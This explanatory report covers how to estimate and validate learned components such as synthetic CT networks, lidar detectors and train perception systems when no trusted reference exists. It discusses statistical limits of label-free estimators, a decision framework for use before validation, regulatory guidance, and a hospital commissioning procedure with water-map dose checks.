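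Valindria and colleagues tested this on whole-body MRIs of 35 healthy volunteers, with 15 organs and bones in each. The best version aligned the new scan with each old one and transferred the outline to it. Its estimates were off by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, and it sorted outlines correctly into good, medium and bad in 81% to 89% of cases. The version that used a small neural network as the second model had average errors above 0.2.

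The method assumes that the second model will do well on at least one old scan if it learned from a good outline, and on none if it learned from a bad one. When the researchers deliberately degraded the outlines, this assumption failed for the bladder. Even a bad outline seems to have taught the second model enough to outline the bladder well on an old scan, so the bad outline got a good estimate. The method can also underrate a correct outline of unusual anatomy, because the second model may do badly on every scan in the database. A version based on random forests also failed to predict the average distance between the outline and the true surface (the correlation was 0.02). This is a serious limitation for radiotherapy, where planners set margins in millimetres.

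### Why no method works for every change

Garg and colleagues compared the confidence and disagreement methods after temperature scaling. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change in the data | Mean confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes in ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Artificial blur and noise in small photographs | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
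| Different Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold did best in every row, but all three methods had large errors when the images showed subgroups that were absent from training. A new hospital's patients may also include subgroups that were absent from training.

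A better method could reduce these errors, but Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every possible change. Old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones determine the new accuracy only if a further assumption fixes how likely each answer is to be correct for each new input.

For example, suppose a network calls a skin lesion dangerous if its border is irregular. At the old clinic, 100 of 1,000 lesions are dangerous. An irregular border appears on 90 of these and on 90 of the harmless ones, so the network makes 10 misses and 90 false alarms, an error rate of 10%. At a new clinic, half of all lesions have an irregular border. There are at least two possible explanations:

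- The new clinic sees more dangerous lesions, but each kind looks the same as before. Half of its lesions are then dangerous, and the error rate is still 10%.
- The new clinic sees more irregular borders, but they mean the same as before. Half of the irregular lesions are then harmless, and the error rate is about 26%.

Statisticians call the first change label shift and the second covariate shift. Both could produce the same unlabelled photographs, the same network confidence and the same disagreement between copies of the network, so no calculation on these can distinguish the two shifts. The meaning of an irregular border might also have changed, in which case almost any error rate is possible.

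### Newer estimators

Most current estimators assume covariate shift, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). One estimator, importance weighting, gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose a component is 70% accurate on patients who have had brain surgery and 98% accurate on others. If 10% of patients have had brain surgery, its overall accuracy is about 95%, and if 40% have, it should be about 87%. The estimate is wrong if the new site's surgeons use a different implant, because the 70% no longer applies. The paper considers the harder case where the population changes and the data also develop faults.

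*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a method called POT, which uses the mix of answers in the training data as its reference instead of the mix the detector currently reports. Most of its estimates were within 0.1 (10 percentage points) of the true error rate, a margin wide enough to include the 8-point miss in the hospital example. The estimates were less sensitive than mean confidence to changes in the reported mix, but they may be wrong if the true mix shifts away from the one in training.

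Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate accuracy separately for each driving situation. Their method needs labelled hits and misses, but it can reveal weaknesses that a single overall figure hides. They grouped street images by weather and time of day and counted how many people an object detector found in each group. The detector found 65% of people overall, 65% in clear daylight and 58% on rainy nights, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. If those 22 cases are independent, the 95% interval is 8% to 45%, so the detector probably does perform worse in those conditions.

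The method assumes that the failure rate is constant within each situation and that each case is recorded under the right situation. Herd and colleagues add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each count, so 5 of 22 becomes 6 of 24, or 25%. If 1% of the clear-daylight cases were mistakenly recorded as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate would double to 51%. Their measure of uncertainty, 2/(n + 2) for n cases, would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate would wrongly appear more certain. They report that such mistakes raise uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with this formula.

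*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes updating the estimate while a self-parking car drives. A Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, combines the object detector's uncertainty with conditions such as light, fog and rain. The updated estimate depends on how accurately those probabilities describe each condition's effect on the detector.

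### A lidar threshold in the rain

Even if uncertainty still ranks cases well, a threshold set under one condition may fail under another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this on four networks that together detected cars in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The system rejected any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Patel and Jung set the threshold under one condition to keep the share of wrong detections among accepted ones below a limit, then used it unchanged under another.

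Ranking quality was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. The table shows three moves in which thresholds set for a 10% limit often let through too many wrong detections.

| Threshold moved | AUROC | Wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|
| From near to far cars (KITTI data) | 0.92 → 0.85 | 34% → 76% |
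| From clear weather to rain (nuScenes data) | 0.84 → 0.86 | 33% → 42% |
| From nuScenes to KITTI, each with its own detector | 0.75 → 0.91 | 35% → 55% |

In rain the ranking was as good as before, but the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%, because there were more wrong detections before filtering and they were spread differently over the frames. On KITTI the ranking improved, but uncertainty values were lower, so the threshold set on the earlier data set accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. A tester who looked only at AUROC, which measures the ranking, would have missed both failures.

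After a move, some thresholds still met a stricter limit of 1% but accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. When the system rejects a correct detection, the motion planner does not receive that car.

Counting each frame as an independent case overstates the evidence for these results. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, no move clearly failed, but there was also too little data to establish that the 1% limit was met. Establishing that would take at least 299 error-free recordings to select a threshold and 368 more to test it, and the nuScenes validation set has 150. The failure in rain is therefore plausible but not established.

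### What the estimates can be used for

Confidence is useful for choosing which cases to review. In the hospital example, suppose 70 of the 150 errors are among the 120 cases with confidence below the threshold. Staff who review those cases find errors in 58% of them, compared with 15% of a random sample. However, the other 80 errors are among the 880 cases with high confidence.

A fall in estimated accuracy is also a good reason to raise an alarm and investigate, but a steady estimate is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Accuracy may drop by 10 points while mean confidence drops by only 2 points.

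None of these estimates should be the only support for a safety claim. Each depends on an assumption about the correct answers for the new cases, and the hospital can test that assumption only by obtaining some of those answers. The estimates are also too imprecise for strict requirements. If at most 1% of cases may fail, a method that is typically off by 2 percentage points cannot distinguish a component that fails on 1% of cases from one that fails on 3%.

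If a hospital takes real CTs at a new site, as it would to check a latent-class model, it should calculate the failure rate only from the randomly chosen patients. Including patients picked because their synthetic CTs looked uncertain would probably overstate the failure rate.

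## When validation against a trusted reference must come before use

An operator without a trusted reference for a learned component still has to decide whether to use the component. Sometimes a check later in the pipeline makes it reasonable to start using it and collect correct answers along the way. In other cases, nobody should rely on the component until someone has compared it with a trusted reference. Six questions separate these cases. They are a synthesis, not an official standard.

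1. Could an undetected error cause serious or irreversible harm?
2. Does anything later in the pipeline catch the error in time?
3. Has anyone shown that this check detects errors of the size that matters?
4. Could the component and the check fail on the same case?
5. Is there a fallback, an older or simpler procedure that can take over?
6. Can the operator obtain a reference for at least a sample of cases?

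### Working through the questions

The operator should judge the harm by tracing the largest error the component could plausibly make through the rest of the pipeline. For example, a network that predicts scan times for a hospital's daily schedule may cause delays but no injury, so the hospital can start using it and correct it if the schedule slips. The other five questions matter only when an undetected error could do serious or lasting harm.

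A check is in time if a person or system can respond before the harm occurs. In radiotherapy, this depends on the treatment schedule. Suppose a detector panel behind the patient shows that the first session's dose was 6% too high. If the hospital planned 30 equal sessions and corrects the other 29, the total dose is only 0.2% too high. If it planned a single large session, the patient has already received the full 6% excess.

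The operator also needs evidence that the check detects errors of the size that matters, for example from planted faults. A check with that evidence reduces the number of comparisons with a trusted reference. Let p be the component's failure rate, s the check's sensitivity and q the highest acceptable rate of undetected failures. The requirement is

(1 − s)p ≤ q,

so the component may fail on up to q/(1 − s) of cases. The table shows the approximate evidence needed when q is 0.1%.

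| Sensitivity of the check | Planted faults needed, all caught | Highest acceptable failure rate of the component | Reference cases needed, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 80% | 14 | 0.5% | 600 |
| 90% | 29 | 1% | 300 |
| 95% | 59 | 2% | 150 |

The claims about the check and the component each have 95% confidence, so we can have at least 90% confidence that both are true. A good check removes the need for most of the reference cases, but the hospital still needs some.

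The saving also depends on real failures being as easy to detect as the planted ones. If implants cause half of the component's failures and the check misses them all, the check's sensitivity falls from 95% to 47.5%. A component that fails on 2% of cases then produces undetected failures in 1.05% of cases, ten times the limit. The operator should therefore list the inputs, training data and assumptions that the component and the check share, and exclude cases in which these could mislead both.

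A check should be tested in the conditions in which it will be used. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes how the UK's device regulator and product developers tested seven medical AI products. One product, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. Its developers built a guardrail against prompts meant to make the software act beyond its purpose. The guardrail significantly reduced such behaviour in offline tests but had no significant effect in live use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the software. A second safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings.

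A person who reviews every output is also a check, and the reviewer's sensitivity to errors can change. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, or about one error in 90 outputs. Participants in MHRA's workshops expected reviewers to look less carefully as they came to trust such a product. Their expectation is not a measurement, but it is a good reason to measure a reviewer's sensitivity more than once.

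An alarm helps only if the operator has a fallback. If a hospital treats 40 patients a week and its check flags 10% of them, it needs four free CT appointments every week and staff who can still plan from a CT.

The answers lead to one of five decisions. Here, a check is adequate if it gives its result in time, its sensitivity has been measured, and it is unlikely to fail together with the component.

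| Answers | Decision |
|---|---|
| No serious harm possible | Use, with monitoring |
| Serious harm possible; adequate check and fallback; reference obtainable for a sample | Limited use while collecting the sample |
| Serious harm possible; adequate check and fallback; no reference obtainable | Limited use only if the check alone keeps undetected failures rare enough |
| Serious harm possible; no adequate check or no fallback; reference obtainable | Trusted reference first |
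| Serious harm possible; no adequate check or no fallback; no reference obtainable | No use |

Limited use means the operator runs every case through the check, stays within the conditions where the check has worked, and caps the number of cases until the reference sample is large enough. The cap matters because the failure rate is still unknown. If the component fails on 10% of cases, a check with 95% sensitivity misses a failure in one of every 200 cases.

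When no reference is obtainable, the share of cases the check flags still gives an upper limit on the component's failure rate. If the check flags a share f of all cases, the failures it catches cannot exceed that share, so sp ≤ f, where s is the check's sensitivity and p is the failure rate. The rate of undetected failures is then at most f(1 − s)/s. With 5% of cases flagged, this limit is about 0.26% at a sensitivity of 95% and 1.25% at 80%. The limit is valid only if the check has sensitivity s on the component's real failures, which nobody can confirm without a reference. The calculation is therefore the weakest basis for use in the table, and it suits only components whose errors the operator understands well enough to plant realistically.

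### Three cases

A hospital might use a synthetic CT network with a physics check and a real CT as the fallback. An undetected dose error could do serious harm, so whether the hospital can use the network before validating it against a trusted reference depends on the physics check. If the only check is a second dose calculation on the same synthetic CT, validation must come first, because that calculation repeats every density error.

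The panel that measures the radiation leaving the patient is a better check, and it can also detect implants that the MRI does not show. If staff have shown that the panel detects dose errors of 2%, limited use of the network is reasonable for treatments with many sessions. Patients treated in a single session still need a real CT because the panel's result would come too late. The hospital can also take a real CT of each of its first patients, which supplies the reference sample and keeps those patients from depending on the network alone.

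A driverless freight train might use a network that processes camera images and sends its output straight to the brakes. At 120 km/h, with a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², the train needs about 1.1 km to stop. If the network misses a car on a level crossing, no later stage checks the track, so nothing triggers the safe fallback of stopping the train. Testers can obtain a reference by placing obstacles at surveyed positions on a closed line, so they should do this before the train enters service.

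In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) analysed a train design that changes some of these answers. It uses learned components only for perception, and engineers can certify the remaining stages by conventional means. Three subsystems, each with two channels, look for obstacles, and the train falls back to a safe state unless all three agree. Peleska and colleagues calculated a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at speeds up to 120 km/h, even if every sensor is a camera.

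That figure assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose each of three detectors misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, all three miss one obstacle in a billion. If instead 1% of each detector's misses happen in scenes that blind all three, such as thick fog, they jointly miss about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as many. Gottschalk and colleagues measured far more overlap than that between image classifiers. The design therefore needs less reference evidence for each detector, but it also requires measuring how often the detectors fail together. Peleska and colleagues themselves consider safety assurance for driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible today. Nobody has published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection above 120 km/h, and the questions rule out use at those speeds until someone measures them.

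The third case is a network that predicts, at the end of lung radiotherapy, which patients will develop serious lung inflammation within six months. Whether an error does harm depends on how staff use the prediction. If they add a visit for flagged patients and keep everyone's routine visits, a patient the network misses still gets the usual care, so the hospital can start using the network before validating it against a trusted reference. If staff cancel routine visits for patients with a low predicted risk, a patient the network misses loses the visit that would have caught the inflammation, so the hospital must validate the network first.

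A hospital can get a trusted reference from past patients whose outcomes are known, and then from a silent trial, in which the network makes predictions that staff do not see. If staff saw the predictions, they would treat flagged patients early, which could prevent the illness and make correct warnings look like false alarms. A silent trial is slow. At 200 patients a year, a trial of 200 patients takes a year. If 20 of them fall ill and the network flagged 16 of those 20, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%.

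### A proxy that misled

An algorithm used in American hospitals shows what can happen when a predictor is tested against the wrong measure. The hospitals used it to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's future health costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients.

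*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because they cost less than equally ill White patients, partly due to poorer access to care. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

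The component and the check both treated cost as if it were need, so asking whether they could fail together would have exposed the problem before use. Comparing the component's output with health records for a sample of patients, which hospitals already held, would then have measured the problem. These records are only a partial reference because people with poor access to care also receive fewer diagnoses, so the true gap may have been larger.

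### What rules and guidance require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was dealing with imperfect references before it regulated neural networks. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, issued in March 2007, covers tests with a positive or negative result. It treats the best available method of establishing a patient's condition as the reference standard, so the reference need not be perfect. If a maker compares its test with a weaker method, the FDA recommends reporting "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity.

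The Gray Sheet's *FDA diagnostics guidance* reports that the FDA guidance emphasizes the problems of discrepant resolution. This practice re-examines only the cases where the new test and the comparison method disagree, so errors shared by both remain.

MHRA came to a similar view with PANProfiler, a product that reads tissue images from bowel cancer. Whether to report accuracy or agreement depends on whether a gold standard exists. Calling the score "agreement" instead of "accuracy" when there is no gold standard makes the report honest, but it doesn't show how much agreement is enough for safe use. The FDA document also covers how to report studies, not how to design them, and a density map has no positive or negative result.

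The FDA's newer draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that makers describe how they established their reference, how uncertain it is, and what they did when it was equivocal or missing for some cases. It offers no route for a device that has no reference at all. In July 2026 it was still a draft marked "Not for implementation", and the final version was on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda, which holds its lower-priority topics. The FDA has finished related guidance on plans in which a maker agrees future updates to an AI device with the regulator in advance. It issued that guidance in August 2025, according to National Law Review. Under such a plan, an operator still has to ask whether reference evidence for the old version applies to the new one.

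The EU AI Act (2024) requires makers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the makers must declare that level in the instructions. These duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The Act does not specify how to measure accuracy when correct answers are missing. Its accuracy duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own legislation.

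For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera network that misreads an unusual scene. It requires developers to set criteria for the remaining risk and to look for both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Neither the developers nor the standard can provide a correct answer in advance for a scenario that nobody foresaw.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies them to a network that detects stop signs. The hazard analysis leads to three requirements:

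- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 m.
- It must avoid a false detection in more than 99% of frames without one.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

The reference is a set of boxes that trained staff draw around the signs in about 52,000 images, with random checks of their work. People outside the development team prepare the final test data.

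Such boxes are a good reference for whether the network found a sign, but they do not contain the sign's distance. Hawkins notes that developers have to calculate distances from the images to justify the link to the 1.2 m limit. If they use the same camera calibration as the car, a calibration error affects both the network's answer and the reference. Using a surveyed road would avoid this shared error.

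Hawkins requires the network to be no worse than a competent human driver in fog, and tests it by adding artificial haze to existing images. The boxes around the signs remain correct because the signs have not moved. But the test compares the network with a fixed score, which the chosen network meets up to a haze level of 0.5. It does not measure how human drivers perform.

Two of the requirements Hawkins lists matter when there is no trusted reference. Every test case must have pass or fail criteria, but developers cannot write these for a scene if nobody knows the correct interpretation. If a component meets its requirements only for some inputs, its developers must report this to the team designing the rest of the vehicle. This reporting requirement is a sound basis for limited use, provided the developers count any input not tested against a reference as one for which the component fails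 its requirements.

Aviation guidance mostly starts from labelled data. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers networks that learn from "correct examples" and do not change afterwards. It lists the evidence a certifier should expect, including representative, complete and accurate data, but leaves open how much evidence is sufficient. In its own 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience there. In a 2024 concept paper on systems that assist people or work alongside them, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define and verify the quality of their data. None of these documents provides a substitute for labels when nobody can determine the correct ones.

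For radiotherapy, *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024) contains 19 statements from the European and American professional societies, each graded as recommended or highly recommended. Its eleven main topics include testing, outcome prediction and quality assurance after updates, but not the absence of a trusted reference. A hospital without one has to build its own argument and persuade its regulator or its physicists to accept it.

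### Whether supervised use can supply the evidence

Some researchers and regulators hold that no safety claim can be justified without a reference. Without correct answers, an operator cannot calculate a failure rate, and agreement between methods does little to rule out errors they share. Permission to use a component may also remove the incentive to validate it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Lunde argues that a device should no longer be considered ready just because it has been cleared.

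These devices were already on the market, so the count suggests that use does not produce evidence by itself. The count does not show that the other 1,354 devices are inaccurate. A network that measures heart volume can match a trusted reference even if no trial has tested whether patients live longer. The search may also have missed trials that do not name the device.

The opposing view is that supervised, staged use produces the evidence. Controlled tests can mislead, as with the TORTUS guardrail, and the existing reference is sometimes worse than the component. Octopath, another product in the MHRA programme, detected 32% more dividing cells in tissue images than pathologists did, and molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. A test that took the pathologists as correct would have counted the extra detections as false alarms. The stain is the better reference here,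 so the example supports finding a better reference rather than doing without one.

In September 2026, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body, recommended authorising new AI models in stages, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Makers would first deploy a model under close supervision and tight guardrails, and receive fuller authorisation after showing that it is safe and effective in real use. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* states that suitable partners would be healthcare providers that can demonstrate they are ready for AI. The proposal is not yet policy, but a cross-government response will follow, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

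The comparison with learner drivers also shows where the two sides differ. A driving instructor can see the road and so knows when the learner has made a mistake. Similarly, a doctor who reads a draft note heard the conversation. An MRI does not show the patient's density, so staff who supervise a synthetic CT need a real CT for some patients. Nobody supervising a six-month prediction knows the outcome when the prediction is made. Staged use therefore produces evidence immediately for learner drivers and draft notes, but for synthetic CT only if the hospital pays for reference scans. For six-month predictions, the evidence comes only after a delay, during which staff must not let the predictions change the outcome.

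Supervision also has to stay effective, because cases that appear correct are weaker evidence when reviewers become less careful. The developers of two products in the MHRA programme raised this problem, and participants suggested tracking how long reviewers spend on each output and how much of it they change. Both measures are proxies, since a reviewer who works quickly and changes little may be careless or may have nothing to correct.

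There is therefore a good case for staged use when the supervisor has a source of correct answers and the permission expires unless the evidence is provided. Lunde's count strongly supports setting an expiry date, because without one a first stage can become permanent, as clearance has for many devices.

Even a well-run stage will not fully validate some components. Eye2Gene, a product for detecting genetic eye disease, serves small groups of patients, and genetic tests are inconclusive in many of them. Waiting for a complete reference could deny those patients the tool indefinitely, while their doctors go on making the same judgement with no better way to check it. Limited use can be reasonable if Eye2Gene only suggests which genes to test and a doctor can reject its advice. Using its output to decide against a genetic test would remove one of the few sources of correct answers.

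## Commissioning the component on site

A hospital that decides to use a learned component still has to show that the component works with the hospital's own scanners, patients and staff. Physicists had little guidance on this when Brouwer, Dinkla and colleagues surveyed them for *Machine learning applications in radiation oncology* (2020). Of the 114 who answered the questions on commissioning, 51% reported subjective evaluation, such as staff inspecting the results by eye. Only 22% had done a risk analysis, and 7% gave the number of patients they had tested.

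Hospitals have since published whole programmes, and the steps below follow the order that emerges from them.

1. Fix the intended use and the exclusions.
2. Test the component on local data.
3. Run the old and new methods side by side while the old one still supplies the reference.
4. Use the results to set tolerances for the routine check.
5. Test the whole pipeline from end to end.
6. Rehearse failures and the fallback.
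7. Release the component in stages.
8. Write down the safety argument and its remaining doubts.

### Intended use and exclusions

University Hospital Zurich installed an MRI scanner for radiotherapy in April 2023. Siemens Healthineers, which makes the hospital's synthetic CT software, requires only that staff use it for the pelvis or brain and position the patient properly. Nella and colleagues used the literature and their own experience to draw up a longer list of patients who must have a real CT.

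| Patients excluded | Reason |
|---|---|
| Positioning equipment unsuitable for MRI | No MRI possible in the treatment position |
| Target extends above the third lumbar vertebra (pelvis) or below the first neck vertebra (brain) | Outside the software's intended use |
| Very large patients with MRI artefacts around the target | Unreliable skin outline |
| Unusual position, strongly tilted or rolled | Unreliable synthetic CT |
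| Open skull after surgery | The synthetic CT shows the skull closed |
| Hip implant, or a target entirely in bone | Outside the scope of the study |

They also left out stereotactic brain treatments, which aim high doses at small targets. The equipment that holds the head still for these treatments is dense but gives no MRI signal.

Patients whom a hospital excludes must have a CT appointment, but it needs evidence to include them. The hospital should mark the exclusions that exist only because nobody has tested the component on those patients, since it can lift them later. It should also confirm the final list on new patients, because if staff exclude a group after seeing the component fail on it, results on the remaining test cases will look better than results on future patients.

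### Tests on local data

The Council of the American College of Radiology (2026) has approved recommendations on AI in imaging that include commissioning on site. The text put to the Council, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, calls this local acceptance testing. The physicians who will use a product first agree on what counts as acceptable performance for each relevant patient group. They then test it on local images from a range of scanner makes, models and protocols, including poor-quality images. They can use a separate test system or give the product to a few users first.

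The recommendations are for diagnostic imaging, and they don't specify how many cases to use or what to do when correct answers are missing. Setting the limits before seeing the results is still good practice for synthetic CT, because staff who have already invested in a product may otherwise find reasons to accept however it performs.

Measured performance depends on whether the test cases are typical or difficult. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, added difficult images to the test sets for two networks, one that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway track, and the measured performance of both fell. A hospital needs difficult cases, such as patients with surgical plates, to find out where the software fails. It should keep them separate from the random or consecutive series it uses to estimate the failure rate.

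The comparison itself can create errors. At Karolinska University Hospital, Emin and colleagues first compared doses on synthetic and real CTs that had different voxel sizes. The near-maximum dose to the optic chiasm, a small structure where the optic nerves cross, differed by 4.2% on average. After they resampled both images to the same grid, the average differences for all organs were within 1.3%.

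### Running the old and new methods side by side

A hospital can plan treatment on the real CT and compute the synthetic one only for comparison, which exposes patients to no new risk. It can also plan on the synthetic CT and keep the real one as a backup. The second arrangement also tests whether staff can work with the new images, but it makes the patient's dose depend on the component. Karolinska did both, starting with the safer arrangement.

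The Zurich programme had a preparatory phase and a commissioning phase, each with 10 brain, 10 male pelvic and 10 female pelvic patients. The 30 patients in the preparatory phase were treated between March 2022 and March 2023, before the new scanner arrived. The hospital planned their treatment conventionally, using MRIs from the radiology department taken in the ordinary diagnostic position. Nella and colleagues used these scans to develop the routine checks, so they had working software and provisional tolerances when the new scanner came into use.

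During commissioning, staff scanned 30 new patients in the treatment position and planned their treatment on the synthetic CT. All 30 completed treatment on these plans. Each patient also had a real CT, and when Nella and colleagues recalculated the plans on the real CTs, the mean target dose differed by less than 2% in every patient and by less than 1% in most.

They traced most of the larger deviations to differences between the scans being compared. Some pelvic patients had lain differently in the two scanners, including a man whose 1.6% deviation almost disappeared once they deformed the CT to correct for this. In three other men, the body outline had changed between scans, and the target dose differed by slightly more than 1%.

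The dose differences in two brain patients are harder to explain in this way. In one, the target dose differed by more than 1% and the near-maximum dose to the brainstem by up to 3%. In the other, the dose deviated by 3% to 4% because the target lay in the air cavities around the nose. Nella and colleagues say this needs further investigation. MRI shows air and bone poorly, so the synthetic CT may well be the cause. Their exclusion list does not cover such targets, and a hospital that copies it should consider adding them.

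### Setting tolerances for the routine check

Once the hospital stops taking real CTs, it needs a check that works without them. In Zurich, a script copies each approved plan onto a simpler density map, recalculates the dose with the same beams and compares the mean target dose with that from the synthetic CT. The hospital uses two such maps and keeps the real CT as the fallback.

| Check | Density map | Accepted deviation in mean target dose | When staff use it |
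|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Whole body set to water | −1% to +4% | Every patient |
| Standard densities (pelvis only) | Air −1000, fat −75, soft tissue 7 and bone 400 Hounsfield units | −2% to +2% | When the water check fails, and monthly |
| Real CT | New scan | – | When both other checks fail |

Software can do the entire water check, but using standard densities requires someone to outline the tissues by hand. This was not feasible for the brain because staff could not reliably distinguish air from bone on the MRI, so a brain patient who fails the water check needs a CT.

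Nella and colleagues set both tolerances from the largest deviations among the first 30 patients. The water map almost always gives a higher dose than the synthetic CT, because water weakens the beam less than bone does. The average excess was below 2% in the pelvis and below 3% in the brain, and no patient exceeded 4%.

The bone value was chosen by trying several in five pelvic patients. At 400 Hounsfield units, the recalculated dose stayed within 1% of the original plan, although these patients' bone averaged 304. A hospital that tunes a check like this should compare it with plans calculated on real CTs. If the check is tuned to agree with the synthetic CT, it will miss any constant error in how the software represents bone.

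Limits based on past deviations keep false alarms rare, but they do not show which errors the check misses. For a different check, the visual inspection of each synthetic CT, Emin and colleagues at Karolinska instead based the limit on how errors affect the dose. They simulated the effect of image artefacts in patients with glioblastoma, and then set 3 cm as the largest acceptable artefact.

### What the water check lets through

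Let w be the amount by which the water map overstates the true dose, and e the amount by which the synthetic CT overstates it. The check compares the two calculated doses, so its reading is w − e. A patient passes if

−1% ≤ w − e ≤ 4%, which is the same as w − 4% ≤ e ≤ w + 1%.

For a pelvic patient whose normal reading is +1.5%, any error between −2.5% and +2.5% passes. This range is wider than the 2% that Nella and colleagues accept for clinical use. For a brain patient whose normal reading is +2.5%, the range is −1.5% to +3.5%. The tumour could then receive 3.5% less than planned without triggering an alarm, and there is no second check for the brain.

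The normal reading varies between patients, and Nella and colleagues report a standard deviation below 1%. The table compares their limits with narrower ones centred on the average reading, assuming that readings are normally distributed with a mean of 1.5% and a standard deviation of 0.7%.

| Error in the synthetic CT dose | Flagged at −1% to +4% | Flagged at +0.1% to +2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 0.1% | 5% |
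| 1% | 2% | 28% |
| 2% | 24% | 80% |
| 3% | 76% | 99% |
| 4% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

These figures fit Nella and colleagues' claim that the water check finds large outliers. They also say that standard densities improve detection to the 2% level. But staff use standard densities only after the water check has failed, or once a month. Most 2% errors pass the water check, so they seldom prompt staff to use the more accurate check.

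The cheapest way for the hospital to narrow this gap is to set separate, tighter limits for each part of the body. In the example, 5% of good cases would then fail the water check, but those in the pelvis would go on to the standard densities instead of straight to a CT. The hospital would need more than 20 patients per body site to estimate the normal spread well.

It could also use standard densities for every pelvic patient, perhaps with software that outlines the tissues. *A Review of the Australian MRI Linac Program* describes two Australian prostate treatment trials, with more than 200 patients, that used a related method. The limit would still need tightening, because a 2% limit catches only about half of 2% errors.

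Neither change would reveal a wrong body outline, because both maps take the outline from the same MRI as the synthetic CT. If distortion moves the skin inwards by 5 mm on every side, all the calculated doses are about 2% too high and the readings hardly change. A cone-beam CT at the first treatment would show the true outline. Karolinska uses a cone-beam CT to recalculate the dose when a patient has an artefact near the target and close to the size limit.

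### Testing the whole pipeline

Stages that work correctly on their own can still fail when connected. Staff should therefore run test cases all the way from the scanner to the accelerator, using a phantom to measure the delivered dose and patients to test the steps that a phantom does not need.

In Zurich, memory limits forced the hospital to reduce the resolution of synthetic CTs of the brain, and planners could not use one of their tools as a result. At Karolinska, the MRI did not show the treatment couch, which planners need to see to check that the machine can rotate without hitting it, so staff attach markers to the couch before each scan. The hospital also had to choose between its own table for converting Hounsfield units to density and the software maker's. The two gave almost the same doses, so the hospital kept its own table for all patients to remove the risk of someone selecting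 the wrong one.

The hospital has to test the synthetic CT for each of its uses. Staff may use it to position the patient under the beam as well as to calculate the dose, and an image that gives the right dose may still show bones in the wrong place. Nella and colleagues evaluated positioning separately.

When a test fails, the tester should establish whether the software or the way staff used it caused the failure. Lee and colleagues obtained a synthetic CT for 25 of 28 patients and sorted the problems into these two groups. The problems with use were patients moving between MRI sequences, poorly positioned receiver coils and external markers that interfered with the image. Better procedures can reduce all three. The software's own errors, such as those around surgical mesh, require the hospital to review each case and sometimes exclude the patient.

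### Rehearsing failure and the fallback

Staff should cause failures on purpose before real ones occur. They can submit an MRI with missing slices, a scan of an excluded patient, or a finished synthetic CT in which they have replaced bone with soft tissue. They should check who receives the alarm, whether the system blocks the plan, and how long it takes to produce a new plan from a CT.

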